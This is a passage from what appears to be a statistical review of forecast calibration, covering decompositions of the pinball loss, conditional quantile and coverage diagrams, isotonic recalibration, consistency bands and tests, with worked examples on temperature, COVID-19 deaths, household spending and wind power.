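| X + 1.28 (perfect) | 0.1755 | 0 | 0 | 0.0727 |
| 1.81 every day | 0.2482 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2X + 1.81 (overreacting) | 0.2482 | 0 | 0.0727 | 0.0727 |
| 2X + 2.81 (overreacting, and 1 too high) | 0.2936 | 0.0454 | 0.0727 | 0.0727 |

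Uncertainty is 0.2482 in every row. The overreacting forecaster scores exactly as badly as one who ignores X and issues the long-run quantile every day, at this level and every other. Using the information in X improves the score by 0.0727, but exaggerating it worsens the score by the same amount. Recalibration would make the overreacting forecaster perfect, but not the one who ignores X.

The same split shows how real forecasts with similar scores differ. *Model diagnostics and forecast evaluation for quantiles*, a 2023 review by Tilmann Gneiting, Wolffram and others that is reprinted in Wolffram's thesis, applies it to forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in US states. At level 0.25, the mean pinball loss was 12.2 for the main ensemble of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, 12.4 for a rival ensemble from Karlsruhe and 19.3 for a simple baseline. The Karlsruhe ensemble was very well calibrated,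 while the main ensemble was better at distinguishing weeks and states with many deaths from those with few.

For the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, Gneiting and Resin found that miscalibration of the 0.75-quantile generally grew with the forecast horizon while discrimination shrank. From four quarters ahead, miscalibration exceeded discrimination, so a constant 0.75-quantile would have scored better, although nobody could have known the right constant beforehand.

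A constant shift does not suit every quantity. Subtracting two deaths from every prediction would make the 0.1-quantile negative in some weeks, and adding a constant to every wind power prediction could put some of them above the farm's capacity. The algebra can still hold then, but the unconditional part does not correspond to a sensible correction.

### Which kinds of calibration imply which

Conditional calibration at every level is one of several requirements that a predictive distribution can meet. Statisticians have given each its own name.

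| Name | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | outcomes follow the predicted distribution among the cases that share it | practical only for yes-or-no events |
| Quantile calibration | conditional calibration at every level | conditional quantile diagrams, one per level |
| Threshold calibration | for every value t, the stated probabilities of an outcome of t or less are calibrated | binary diagrams, one per value |
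| Probabilistic calibration | the PIT is uniform | coverage diagram or PIT histogram |
| Marginal calibration | the average of the predicted distributions equals the overall distribution of the outcomes | average stated probability against overall frequency, for each value t |

Auto-calibration implies all the other forms of calibration. Threshold calibration always implies marginal calibration, and quantile calibration always implies correct average coverage. The other implications require conditions. If all the predicted distribution functions are continuous and strictly increasing over the same range of values, quantile calibration also implies a uniform PIT. If the forecaster also chooses from a countable list of distributions, quantile calibration and threshold calibration are equivalent, and either one implies both probabilistic and marginal calibration. Gneiting and Resin suspect that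 the list need not be countable but have no proof. Requiring a countable list is a mild restriction in practice, because a computer can store only finitely many distributions.

None of the weaker properties guarantees a stronger one. The overreacting forecaster has a uniform PIT but fails marginal calibration. On average, this forecaster gives an 11% probability to temperatures more than 3 degrees above usual, which occur on only 1.7% of days. Comparing average probabilities with overall frequencies would therefore have revealed the problem without a conditional diagram.

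Passing both checks is still not enough. Gneiting and Resin give an example with outcomes between 0 and 3 and three equally common kinds of case. Both the forecast and the outcomes are spread evenly within each unit interval.

| Kind of case | Predicted probabilities of 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3 | Actual probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 |
| B | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
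| C | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

The predicted and actual probabilities both average one third for each interval, so the forecasts are marginally calibrated. The PIT is also uniform, and even the conditional quantile diagrams for levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 lie on the diagonal. At level 0.25, for instance, the prediction is 1 in cases B and C. The outcome is at or below 1 in 10% of the B cases and 40% of the C cases, which averages to the correct 25%.

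At level 0.625, the three kinds of case no longer share a predicted value. The predictions are 1.5, 1.75 and 2.25, so the errors become visible. In the A cases, the predicted quantile is 1.5 but the actual quantile is 2.06, and only 55% of outcomes fall at or below the prediction. Correct diagrams at three levels therefore don't prove that the predictions are calibrated at the levels between them.

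The conditions on the predicted distributions also matter, as Resin and colleagues show with an outcome that can only be 1, 2 or 3. Their forecaster is calibrated for every threshold, so the curve in every binary diagram lies on the diagonal. In 60% of cases the predicted median is 1, and half of the outcomes are at or below it. The remaining cases form two groups of equal size, both with a predicted median of 2. In one group 30% of outcomes are at or below the median, and in the other 50% are. Across all cases the share is 46%, when it should be at least half. This cannot happen with a continuous forecast that meets the conditions above.

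A forecast can have both quantile and threshold calibration without being auto-calibrated. Averaging the split of the pinball loss over all levels gives a split of the continuous ranked probability score, which judges the whole distribution at once. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2024), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, object that this measures miscalibration only against individual levels. Measuring it directly against auto-calibration fails if no two predicted distributions are the same. Each group of cases with the same prediction then contains only one case, and the recalibrated forecast puts all its probability on the outcome that occurred. Its score is zero, so the entire score of the original forecast counts as miscalibration.

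Arnold and colleagues compromise by allowing only recalibrated distributions that keep the order of the forecasts. If one predicted distribution is higher than another at every quantile, its recalibrated version may not be lower. The corresponding requirement, isotonic calibration, follows from auto-calibration and implies both quantile and threshold calibration. It is useful only if many pairs of forecasts can be ordered in this way, which is impossible for a narrow distribution and a wide one with the same median.

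### Telling bias from overconfidence

If the curve for level 0.9 is above the diagonal, the predicted 0.9-quantiles are too low. Either the whole predicted distribution is too low, or its centre is right but it is too narrow, and a single conditional quantile diagram doesn't show which.

To see how a second level helps, suppose that the outcome is normal with mean μ and standard deviation 1, where μ changes from day to day. The forecaster knows μ but issues a normal distribution with mean μ + b and standard deviation s. The predicted τ-quantile is q = μ + b + sz and the actual one is μ + z, so

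actual − predicted = −b + (1 − s)z.

This difference is the vertical distance from the diagonal to the curve. It does not depend on μ, so the curve runs parallel to the diagonal.

| Forecaster | Level 0.1 | Level 0.5 | Level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased high (b = 0.5, s = 1) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Biased low (b = −0.64, s = 1) | +0.64 | +0.64 | +0.64 |
| Overconfident (b = 0, s = 0.5) | −0.64 | 0 | +0.64 |
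| Underconfident (b = 0, s = 2) | +1.28 | 0 | −1.28 |
| Biased high and overconfident (b = 0.5, s = 0.5) | −1.14 | −0.50 | +0.14 |

The forecaster who is biased low and the overconfident forecaster have identical curves at level 0.9. At level 0.1, the biased forecaster's curve is above the diagonal and the overconfident forecaster's is below it. Bias moves the curves for both levels in the same direction, whereas overconfidence moves the upper curve up and the lower one down. Underconfidence moves the upper curve down and the lower one up.

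Looking at only one level is risky because bias and spread error can offset each other. In the last row, they nearly cancel at level 0.9, where the curve is only 0.14 above the diagonal. The average of the signed distances at levels 0.1 and 0.9 is −0.50, which is the bias with its sign reversed. Half the difference between these distances, (0.14 + 1.14)/2 = 0.64, is the part due to the spread, and a positive value means overconfidence.

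This arithmetic works because the normal distribution is symmetric and the forecaster has the shape right. If the outcomes are skewed and the predicted distributions are not, the curves for 0.1 and 0.9 will lie at unequal distances from the diagonal even if the predicted median is unbiased. A third diagram, for the median, helps detect this.

The slope of the curve gives information that the coverage diagram does not. A slope below 1 can mean that the forecaster overreacts, as in the temperature example, where the slope is one half at every level. A forecaster whose predictions change too little from day to day has a slope above 1, and one whose changes are unrelated to the outcomes has a flat curve. A forecaster who never changes the prediction has a single point instead of a curve.

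A steep curve can also come from overconfidence. Suppose the median outcome is always the same but some days are much more variable than others, and the forecaster always predicts half the correct spread. Each actual quantile is then twice as far from the median as predicted, so the slope is 2 at both levels 0.9 and 0.1. Quantities such as rainfall or household spending often vary more when they are large, so a steep upper curve alone does not show whether the forecaster reacts too little or is overconfident. The diagram for the median usually helps here too, because a forecaster who reacts too little also has a steep curve there.

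### Above the diagonal in the three plots

The three kinds of reliability diagram are not all read in the same direction. For example, a forecaster's temperature distributions might all be half a degree too high.

| Plot | A point above the diagonal means | Where this forecaster's curve lies |
|---|---|---|
| Binary diagram for "warmer than 20 degrees" | the stated probability was too low | below the diagonal |
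| Binary diagram for "20 degrees or colder" | the stated probability was too low | above the diagonal |
| Coverage diagram | the predicted quantile was too high | above the diagonal |
| Conditional quantile diagram | the predicted quantile was too low | below the diagonal |

The coverage diagram differs from the other two plots because neither of its axes shows the forecaster's predictions. Quantiles that are too high raise the coverage, which moves the points up. In the other two plots, the horizontal axis shows the prediction and the vertical axis shows what it should have been, so a point above the diagonal means that the prediction was too low.

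In binary diagrams, the side of the diagonal on which the curve falls also depends on the choice of event. A forecaster who predicts temperatures that are too high gives too much probability to warm days and too little to cold ones, so replacing the event with its opposite moves the curve to the other side.

In both the coverage diagram and the binary diagram, overconfidence produces a curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it. In the simple case above, a conditional quantile diagram for one level shows a curve on only one side of the diagonal, so readers need to compare diagrams for several levels to see the overconfidence.

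### Household spending and wind power

The 2023 review by Gneiting, Wolffram and others tests three models that predict quantiles of food expenditure from income. It uses data on 235 of the European working-class households whose incomes and food expenditure the statistician Ernst Engel published in 1857. Engel concluded that richer households spend a smaller share of their income on food. The first model fits a straight line at each quantile level. The second fits a straight line to the logarithms of income and expenditure, which allows a curve on the original scale. The third, isotonic regression, assumes only that the quantiles never fall as income rises.

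In the logarithmic model, the estimated slopes lie between 0.80 and 0.92. Doubling a household's income therefore multiplies its predicted expenditure by 1.74 to 1.89, in line with Engel's law.

Wolffram and co-authors first assessed the models on the same households they had fitted them to. Isotonic regression necessarily had perfect diagrams at all five levels they examined, because it sets each prediction to the quantile of the outcomes in a group of neighbouring households, and the conditional quantile diagram compares the prediction with that same quantile. Predicting each household from a model fitted to the other 234 is a fairer test.

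| Level | Model | Mean pinball loss | Unconditional miscalibration | Conditional miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Linear | 17.5 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 20.6 | 32.6 |
| 0.1 | Logarithmic | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 20.6 | 32.6 |
| 0.1 | Isotonic | 18.3 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 19.4 | 32.6 |
| 0.5 | Linear | 38.0 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 69.4 | 98.5 |
| 0.5 | Logarithmic | 37.3 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 69.3 | 98.5 |
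| 0.5 | Isotonic | 37.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 66.2 | 98.5 |
| 0.9 | Linear | 15.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 50.7 | 61.3 |
| 0.9 | Logarithmic | 14.9 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 50.7 | 61.3 |
| 0.9 | Isotonic | 17.8 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 49.5 | 61.3 |

The linear model at level 0.1 is a real but much milder case of the overreacting forecaster. Its average coverage is almost exactly right, with a p-value of 0.98, but a test of conditional calibration gives a p-value of 0.01. The quantile is therefore too high at some predicted values and too low at others, as one would expect from a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. For the logarithmic model the p-value is 0.48, so chance alone could explain its conditional miscalibration of 3.2.

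Because expenditure rises with income, the linear and logarithmic models put the households in nearly the same order. Their discrimination is therefore almost identical, and nearly all of the difference in their losses comes from miscalibration. Isotonic regression has worse calibration and discrimination than the logarithmic model at levels 0.1 and 0.9 because it overfits a small sample. At level 0.1, its loss rises from 12.0 on the households used for fitting to 18.3 on new ones, while the logarithmic model's loss rises from 15.1 to 15.2.

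In the review's other example, from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014, miscalibration adds little to the loss. The task was to forecast the hourly output of Australian wind farms up to 24 hours ahead, as a share of each farm's capacity. For one farm and level 0.75, the mean pinball losses were 0.056 for a method based on isotonic regression, 0.052 for a neural network and 0.051 for a quantile regression forest, which averages over many decision trees. Miscalibration was about 0.001 for all three. Discrimination was 0.052, 0.056 and 0.057, so the forest had the lowest loss because it best distinguished windy hours from calm ones. Correcting its quantiles perfectly in hindsight would have lowered its loss by about 2%.

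## Estimating the curve and its sampling error

With 200 forecasts, an analyst can only estimate the curve in a reliability diagram. The estimate depends on how the analyst groups the cases and on which outcomes happened to occur. Either can bend the curve even when the forecaster has made no mistake.

### Too few bins and too many

Suppose a forecaster predicts a 46%, 48%, 52% and 54% chance of rain on four days, and it rains only on the first two. With ten bins of equal width, the 46% and 48% forecasts share a bin in which the observed frequency is 1, and the other two share a bin in which it is 0. With eleven bins, all four forecasts fall in the bin between 45.5% and 54.5%, where the observed frequency is 0.5. Adding one bin therefore removes the drop from 1 to 0, even though the forecasts and the weather are the same.

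Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, show the same thing with real forecasts. They drew the diagram for one method's 92 daily forecasts of the probability of rain at Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, using nine, ten and eleven bins. The three diagrams differed drastically. Putting equal numbers of cases in each bin does not reliably prevent this, because many forecasts can share a value at the edge of a bin, and a small shift of the edge then moves them all. The instability also affects Murphy's reliability term and can persist in large datasets.

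As the example with five bins showed, wide bins distort even a perfect forecaster's conditional quantile diagram. This discretisation error carries over to Bentzien and Friederichs' split of the pinball loss. For the perfect forecaster in the temperature example and an unlimited number of days, the split at level 0.9 gives:

| Bins with equal numbers of days | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
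| 2 | 0.004 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.064 |
| No binning | 0 | 0.073 |

With two bins, the analyst throws away most of what the forecaster knows about individual days, so discrimination comes out 40% too low.

With a limited number of days, narrow bins cause the opposite error. The analyst fits each bin's quantile to the outcomes in that bin, which lowers the average loss by roughly τ(1 − τ)/(2nf), where n is the number of cases in the bin and f is the density of the outcomes at the quantile. For 200 days in ten bins, the reduction is about 0.013 at level 0.9. The perfect forecaster would appear miscalibrated by about that much, and the estimated discrimination would be too high by nearly as much.

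The best number of bins balances the variance of the estimated curve against its squared bias. With m equally filled bins and n cases, the variance scales as m/n and the squared bias as 1/m², so m should grow as the cube root of n. For example, eight times as many cases justify only twice as many bins. If the number of bins is always ten, the estimate generally won't converge to the true curve as the number of cases grows.

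### Letting the data choose the bins

Isotonic regression, the non-decreasing fit that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana used to repair classifiers, can also draw the diagram. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes it. For predicted quantiles at level τ, the steps are:

1. Sort the cases by predicted quantile and put each distinct prediction in a group of its own.
2. Give each group the τ-quantile of its outcomes.
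3. If a group has a higher value than the next group up, merge the two and take the τ-quantile of the pooled outcomes.
4. Repeat until the values never fall.

For event probabilities, the mean of the zeros and ones takes the place of the quantile. Five predicted medians are enough to show the procedure:

| Predicted median | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 11 | 15 | 13 | 20 | 17 |
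| Recalibrated median | 11 | 13 | 13 | 17 | 17 |

The outcomes 15 and 13 are out of order, so the algorithm pools them. Any value from 13 to 15 is a median of the pair, and the table uses the lowest, 13. The algorithm pools 20 and 17 in the same way. The conditional quantile diagram plots the table's bottom row against its top row, and each pooled group becomes a horizontal segment.

The mean absolute error, which is twice the pinball loss at level 0.5, is 2 for the original forecasts and 1 for the recalibrated ones. The best constant forecast is the median of all five outcomes, 15, and its error is 2.6. Miscalibration is therefore 2 − 1 = 1, discrimination is 2.6 − 1 = 1.6 and uncertainty is 2.6.

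Dimitriadis and colleagues introduced this way of drawing the binary diagram and called it CORP, which stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. "Consistent" means the estimate approaches the true curve as the sample grows, provided the true curve never decreases. "Optimally binned" means no other non-decreasing recalibration of the same forecasts has a better average score under any proper score. Gneiting and Resin extended the method to quantiles and means, and the same optimality holds for both.

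The analyst has nothing to choose, so two people with the same data get the same diagram. At Niamey, the ensemble forecasts of the European weather centre had two long horizontal segments. It rained on 12.5% of the days with forecasts between 17% and 38%, and on 48.1% of the days with forecasts between 40% and 81%. The split of the Brier score for the four methods was:

| Method | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
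|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Long-run rain frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Logistic regression on past data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

Uncertainty was 0.244 throughout, so the uncorrected ensemble scored worse than a constant forecast of the season's rain frequency would have. The diagrams that changed so much with the number of bins were for the corrected ensemble.

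In simulations, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that their curve was closer to the truth than binned curves at every sample size, except when the true curve was almost flat, in which case a very small number of bins did slightly better. If the forecasts can take any value, the curve's typical error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as much data. Halving it takes only four times as much if the forecaster uses just a few distinct values.

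### Small samples and the cost of a rising curve

The miscalibration estimate of 1 in the five-case example is almost certainly too high. The algorithm fitted the recalibrated medians to the outcomes, and three of the five match their outcome exactly. If the outcomes had been 11, 13, 15, 17 and 20, in that order, the forecasts would have been better, with a mean absolute error of 1.2 instead of 2. But because those outcomes are in increasing order, the algorithm would have pooled none of them. Every recalibrated median would have equalled its outcome, and the entire error would have counted as miscalibration.

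According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011), splitting an observed average score generally overstates what recalibration could achieve. The bias is easy to calculate for binned event probabilities. If a calibrated forecaster makes N forecasts, each bin with stated probability p adds p(1 − p)/N to the reliability term on average. With 92 forecasts and ten occupied bins at 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, this comes to 0.018. The two best methods at Niamey had a miscalibration of 0.017 and 0.018. The comparison is rough because isotonic regression fits noise less than ten separate bins do, but values this small are poor evidence of real miscalibration.

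Assuming that the curve never decreases keeps some of the noise out of the estimate. Gneiting and Resin give the example of Pohle's earlier analysis of the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, which was done without this assumption. Discrimination rose noticeably at the two longest horizons, where one would expect it to be lowest. The estimated curves fell in places, and these implausible dips counted as information in the forecasts.

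The assumption can also hide a real decrease in the curve. If a faulty sensor makes a forecaster predict the highest temperatures on cool days, the true curve falls at its upper end, and isotonic regression replaces the fall with a horizontal segment. The diagram still shows miscalibration there, but not that the order of the forecasts is wrong. If a forecaster always gets the order backwards, the whole curve is flat and discrimination is zero, even though the forecasts would be useful if reversed. A scatter plot of outcomes against predictions is an easy way to check for this.

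### How much coverage varies by chance

The coverage diagram needs no bins and no pooling, so its sampling error is simpler. For n independent cases, the standard error of the coverage at level τ is

√(τ(1 − τ)/n).

With 200 cases at level 0.9, the standard error of the observed coverage is 0.021, so a calibrated forecaster's coverage will lie between 0.86 and 0.94 (within 1.96 standard errors of 0.9) in about 95% of samples. Narrowing this range to 0.88–0.92 would take about 860 cases.

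Days are rarely independent, however. A heatwave that the forecaster underestimates can push the temperature above the predicted 0.9-quantile for a week. Suppose such misses have a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, 0.25 over two days, 0.125 over three and so on. After a miss, the probability of another the next day is then 55%, and after a day without one it is 5%. Misses still make up 10% of all days, but the variance of the coverage is larger by a factor of

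(1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3.

The 200 days carry only as much information about coverage as 67 independent ones.

| Level | Usual range, independent days | Usual range, correlated days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.38–0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.69–0.81 | 0.65–0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.83–0.97 |

This approximation is inaccurate at extreme levels. At level 0.99, a calibrated forecaster expects only two misses in 200 independent days and has a 13% chance of having none, so a record with no misses is weak evidence for or against calibration.

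### Consistency bars

In *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, Bröcker and Smith (2006) proposed adding vertical bars to the binary diagram to show the range of chance variation, so that readers don't have to calculate it for every point. Their method takes the stated probabilities as true, simulates rain or no rain for each forecast, recomputes the observed frequencies, and repeats this many times. A 90% consistency bar runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulated frequencies at each point. The method works with any choice of bins.

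If the days are independent, we can calculate the bars exactly for the forecaster who made 100 rain forecasts, each of 10%, 50% or 90%.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | 90% consistency bar | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.025–0.175 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 0.37–0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.80–0.97 | 0.70 |

Only the point for the 90% forecasts lies outside its bar. If those forecasts had been calibrated, the probability of nine or more dry days out of 30 would have been about 0.002. Chance could easily explain the small error in the 10% forecasts, so the evidence for overconfidence comes almost entirely from the high-probability forecasts.

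Each bar accounts for chance variation only at its own point. A calibrated forecaster with three independent points would have up to a 27% chance of at least one falling outside its 90% bar, and more points create more opportunities for a false alarm.

Dimitriadis and colleagues extended the method to isotonic curves, where the bars join into a band. This consistency band lies around the diagonal and shows how far a calibrated forecaster's curve might stray from it. They also offer confidence bands, which lie around the estimated curve and show where the forecaster's true curve might be. The difference matters with little data, because an estimated curve can lie inside a wide consistency band even when the true curve is far from the diagonal. In their simulations, 90% bands of both types had about the right coverage or were slightly too wide.

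The simulation is even simpler for a coverage diagram of full predictive distributions, because a calibrated forecaster's PIT values are uniform. The analyst can draw n uniform random numbers, plot their empirical distribution function and repeat. The resulting band, like the others described so far, assumes that cases are independent. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) notes that the meteorological methods for reliability diagrams, including Bröcker and Smith's, treated forecast-outcome pairs as independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

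### Errors that persist over time

Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010) argued in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables* that the independence assumption fails for forecasts of quantities such as wind speed. Treating cases as independent can be acceptable in a binary diagram, where the cases in one bin may be scattered over the year, but every hour contributes to every point in a coverage diagram.

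They illustrated the problem with almost 1,000 hours of wind measurements at Horns Rev, an offshore wind farm in Denmark. Their forecaster issues the same distribution every hour, the distribution of wind speeds over all those hours, so its coverage is exactly right by construction. But wind speed changes slowly, so a high PIT value usually follows another high one. Forecasts can therefore be calibrated on average without having independent PIT values.

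Pinson and colleagues therefore built the correlation into the consistency bars. They converted each PIT value into the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28, and studied the correlation with standard time-series methods. They then computed the bars from artificial series that imitate a calibrated forecaster whose errors have the same correlation. In simulations, a calibrated forecaster's points fell inside these bars at a rate much closer to the stated one than with bars that assumed independence.

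Each level needs its own bar because persistence affects some levels more than others. If the converted values follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring hours, the correlation between misses is 0.33 at level 0.5 but 0.25 at level 0.9.

Overlapping forecast periods create correlation between forecast errors even if the forecaster uses all available information. An oil price shock, for example, would upset every inflation forecast made in the previous six quarters for a date after the shock. The Bank of England data that Gneiting and Resin examined cover 59 quarters, which contain fewer than ten non-overlapping six-quarter periods. A few shocks could therefore account for much of the apparent miscalibration at the longest horizons.

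### Bands for conditional quantile diagrams

A stated probability of 0.9 fully determines how often it should rain, so simulating outcomes is easy. A predicted 0.9-quantile of 21 degrees implies only that 10% of temperatures should be higher. It leaves open whether the rest lie just below 21 degrees or far below, and the band depends on this. The standard error of an observed τ-quantile is approximately

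√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f,

where f is again the density of the outcomes at the quantile. For 40 normally distributed outcomes at level 0.9, this is 0.27 degrees if the standard deviation is 1 degree, and 0.81 degrees if it is 3.

If the forecaster issued full distributions, the analyst could simulate outcomes from them. But the resulting band relies on the whole distribution being right, while the diagram is meant to test a single quantile. Gneiting and Resin describe a forecaster whose medians are correct but whose distributions are too narrow. The simulated outcomes would lie too close to the medians, which would make the band too narrow, so the curve for the median might fall outside it even though the medians are calibrated.

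Their alternative uses only the predicted quantiles and the outcomes:

1. Subtract each predicted quantile from its outcome to get the errors.
2. Shift all the errors by one constant so that average coverage is right.
3. Draw errors at random, with replacement, and add them to the predictions to create artificial outcomes.
4. Run the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm on the artificial data.
5. Repeat, for example 1,000 times, and take the middle 90% of the curves at each predicted value.

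This assumes that the errors are interchangeable and independent of the predictions, which is doubtful for rain or wind, since high predictions usually come with larger errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 on the half of days with low predictions and 3 on the half with high ones. Even if every 0.9-quantile is correct, mixing the errors gives a standard error of about 0.41 for 40 outcomes at every prediction. The band is then one and a half times as wide as it should be at low predictions and half as wide at high ones, where a calibrated forecaster could easily seem to fail.

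Gneiting and Resin call their method crude but useful for visual checks. The mathematical theory of isotonic quantile regression could supply better bands, but using it requires estimating unknown quantities such as f.

### Formal tests

A test of average coverage at one quantile level needs no such assumptions about the outcomes. If the cases are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, so the test is exact. Bank regulators use this kind of test for value at risk, a predicted quantile of a bank's losses.

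Suppose 30 of 200 outcomes exceed the predicted 0.9-quantile, when the expected number is 20. The two-sided p-value is about 0.03, so the forecasts fail at the 5% level. If misses have the correlation of 0.5 described above, the p-value rises to about 0.17 and the forecasts no longer fail. The test also misses real errors. If the true coverage is 0.85 and days are independent, it would detect the error in only about half of all samples of this size.

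For counts, coverage has to satisfy two inequalities instead of one equation. Gneiting and Resin suggest a one-sided test for each, with a correction for testing twice. Testing many quantile levels also requires a correction, because a calibrated forecaster who issues 23 quantiles would on average fail about one of 23 separate tests at the 5% significance level.

A single test on the PIT values avoids this. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical distance between the coverage curve and the diagonal. With 200 independent cases, it rejects uniformity at the 5% level when this distance exceeds about 0.096. Gneiting and Resin prefer tests of this type to chi-square tests, whose results depend on the choice of bins. Because the threshold allows for chance deviations at all levels at once, the test is necessarily less sensitive at any one level than a binomial test at that level.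 For example, a gap of 0.05 at level 0.9 would be significant in the binomial test but not in this one.

To test conditional calibration, the analyst can compare the miscalibration term for the real data with its values in the simulated datasets used to build the consistency band. If 979 of 999 simulated values are no larger than the real one, the p-value is 1 − 979/1000 = 0.021. The comparison accounts for the inflation of miscalibration in small samples because every simulated dataset goes through the same recalibration as the real data. However, the test's reliability depends on the assumptions behind the simulation.

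With very large samples, by contrast, deviations too small to matter in practice can be statistically significant. Given 100,000 independent cases, a coverage of 0.897 at level 0.9 differs significantly from the nominal value, but hardly anyone would change a decision because of it.

### Smoothed curves, cumulative differences and a Bayesian method

Kernel smoothing replaces bins with weights that decline gradually with distance. The estimated frequency at a stated probability of 0.46 is a weighted average over all cases, with the most weight on forecasts near 0.46. For predicted quantiles, the estimate is a weighted quantile of the outcomes instead. The curve has no jumps at bin edges and can fall as well as rise, so it could reveal the faulty sensor.

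Smoothing requires the analyst to choose how quickly the weights decline. In the four-day example with rain after the 46% and 48% forecasts, normal weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 give an estimated frequency of 0.99 at 0.46. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimate is 0.72. Smoothing also flattens the ends of the curve, because a forecast of 100% has neighbours on one side only. Averaging the differences between outcome and forecast, instead of the outcomes, largely avoids this flattening.

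A plot of cumulative differences needs neither bins nor weights. The analyst sorts the cases from lowest to highest stated probability, keeps a running sum of outcome minus forecast, and divides it by the total number of cases. For the 100 rain forecasts, the result rises to 0.02 after the forty 10% forecasts, stays there through the 50% forecasts, and falls to −0.04 by the end. The slope of the line shows the miscalibration. Over the last 30% of cases the line drops by 0.06, a slope of −0.2, because the observed frequency of 0.7 is 0.2 below the forecast of 0.9.

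For quantiles, the analyst sorts the cases by predicted quantile and adds 1 − τ for each outcome at or below its prediction and −τ for each one above. The chance variation in this sum depends only on τ and the number of cases, not on the unknown density f that makes bands awkward for the conditional quantile diagram. The overreacting temperature forecaster has correct average coverage, so at level 0.9 the line ends near zero. But coverage is too low at low predictions, so the line falls to about −0.05 after the lowest 30% of predictions. With 200 independent days, that is more than four standard deviations from zero. The plot is harder to read than a reliability diagram because readers have to judge slopes instead of heights, and it shows how far off the coverage is but not how many degrees off the predictions are.

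A Bayesian method suits small samples and can ignore errors too small to matter. LeDuc (2026), in *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets*, considers nested prediction sets, such as a 50% interval within a 90% interval. Each outcome falls inside the smallest set, between two sets, or outside them all. LeDuc models the counts in these categories jointly to account for the dependence between coverage at different levels. A prior distribution describes which probabilities are plausible before the data are seen.

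The result is a Bayes factor, the probability of the observed counts if calibration is wrong divided by their probability if it is right. For a single 90% interval with a uniform prior on its true coverage, the Bayes factor is 0.53 if 16 of 20 outcomes fall inside, which slightly favours calibration. It is about 500 if 160 of 200 fall inside, although the observed coverage is 80% in both cases.

LeDuc tried the method on a program that tracks a weight on a spring and is based on the assumption that the spring's force is proportional to its extension. LeDuc counted a Bayes factor above 10 as detecting miscalibration. When the assumption was true, the method raised a false alarm in one of 1,000 trials with 20 cases, and in none with 200 or 2,000. When the assumption was moderately violated, the method detected the miscalibration in 9% of trials with 20 cases, 64% with 200 and 98% with 2,000.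 The analyst can also test whether coverage lies within a tolerance. LeDuc's example allows a deviation of 0.1 × √(α(1 − α)) at nominal coverage α, so a 90% interval passes if its true coverage is between 87% and 93%.

The prior has a strong influence when there are few cases, and LeDuc recommends reporting the prior used. The method also assumes that cases are independent, and LeDuc approximated this by using only every hundredth time step. The ranges below successive predicted quantiles are also nested, so the same algebra should apply to coverage diagrams. LeDuc leaves quantile regression to future work.

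## Hidden subgroups and distribution shift

A reliability diagram averages over the cases used to draw it. Forecasts that are too cautious in some cases and overconfident in others can therefore produce a perfect curve. For the same reason, a good curve for last year's cases may not hold for this year's.

### Errors that cancel between groups

Suppose a forecaster always knows the correct median for tomorrow's temperature and adds 2.05 degrees to get the 0.9-quantile. Temperatures are normally distributed around the median, with a standard deviation of 1 degree on calm days and 2.24 degrees on stormy ones. The temperature is then at or below the predicted quantile on 98% of calm days and 82% of stormy days. If half of the days are stormy, overall coverage is

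0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.90,

and the point for level 0.9 lies exactly on the diagonal of the coverage diagram.

The conditional quantile diagram doesn't show the problem either if storms are equally common at all temperatures. Half of the days with any given prediction are then stormy, and 90% of all days with that prediction have temperatures at or below it. The diagram groups days by their predicted value, which here is unrelated to storms.

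The error still increases the mean pinball loss, which is 0.319 but would fall to 0.285 if the forecaster added 1.28 degrees on calm days and 2.88 on stormy ones. No correction that uses only the predicted value can achieve this, because calm and stormy days have the same predictions.

In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) treat calibration as relative to the information a forecast retains. They split the expected score of a predicted event probability into miscalibration, a "grouping" term for treating different cases alike, and the uncertainty that remains when all inputs are known. In their example, the event has a probability of 0.9 in half the cases and 0.1 in the other half, and the forecast is always 0.5. Miscalibration is zero, so the Brier score of 0.25 consists of 0.16 for grouping and 0.09 for the remaining uncertainty.

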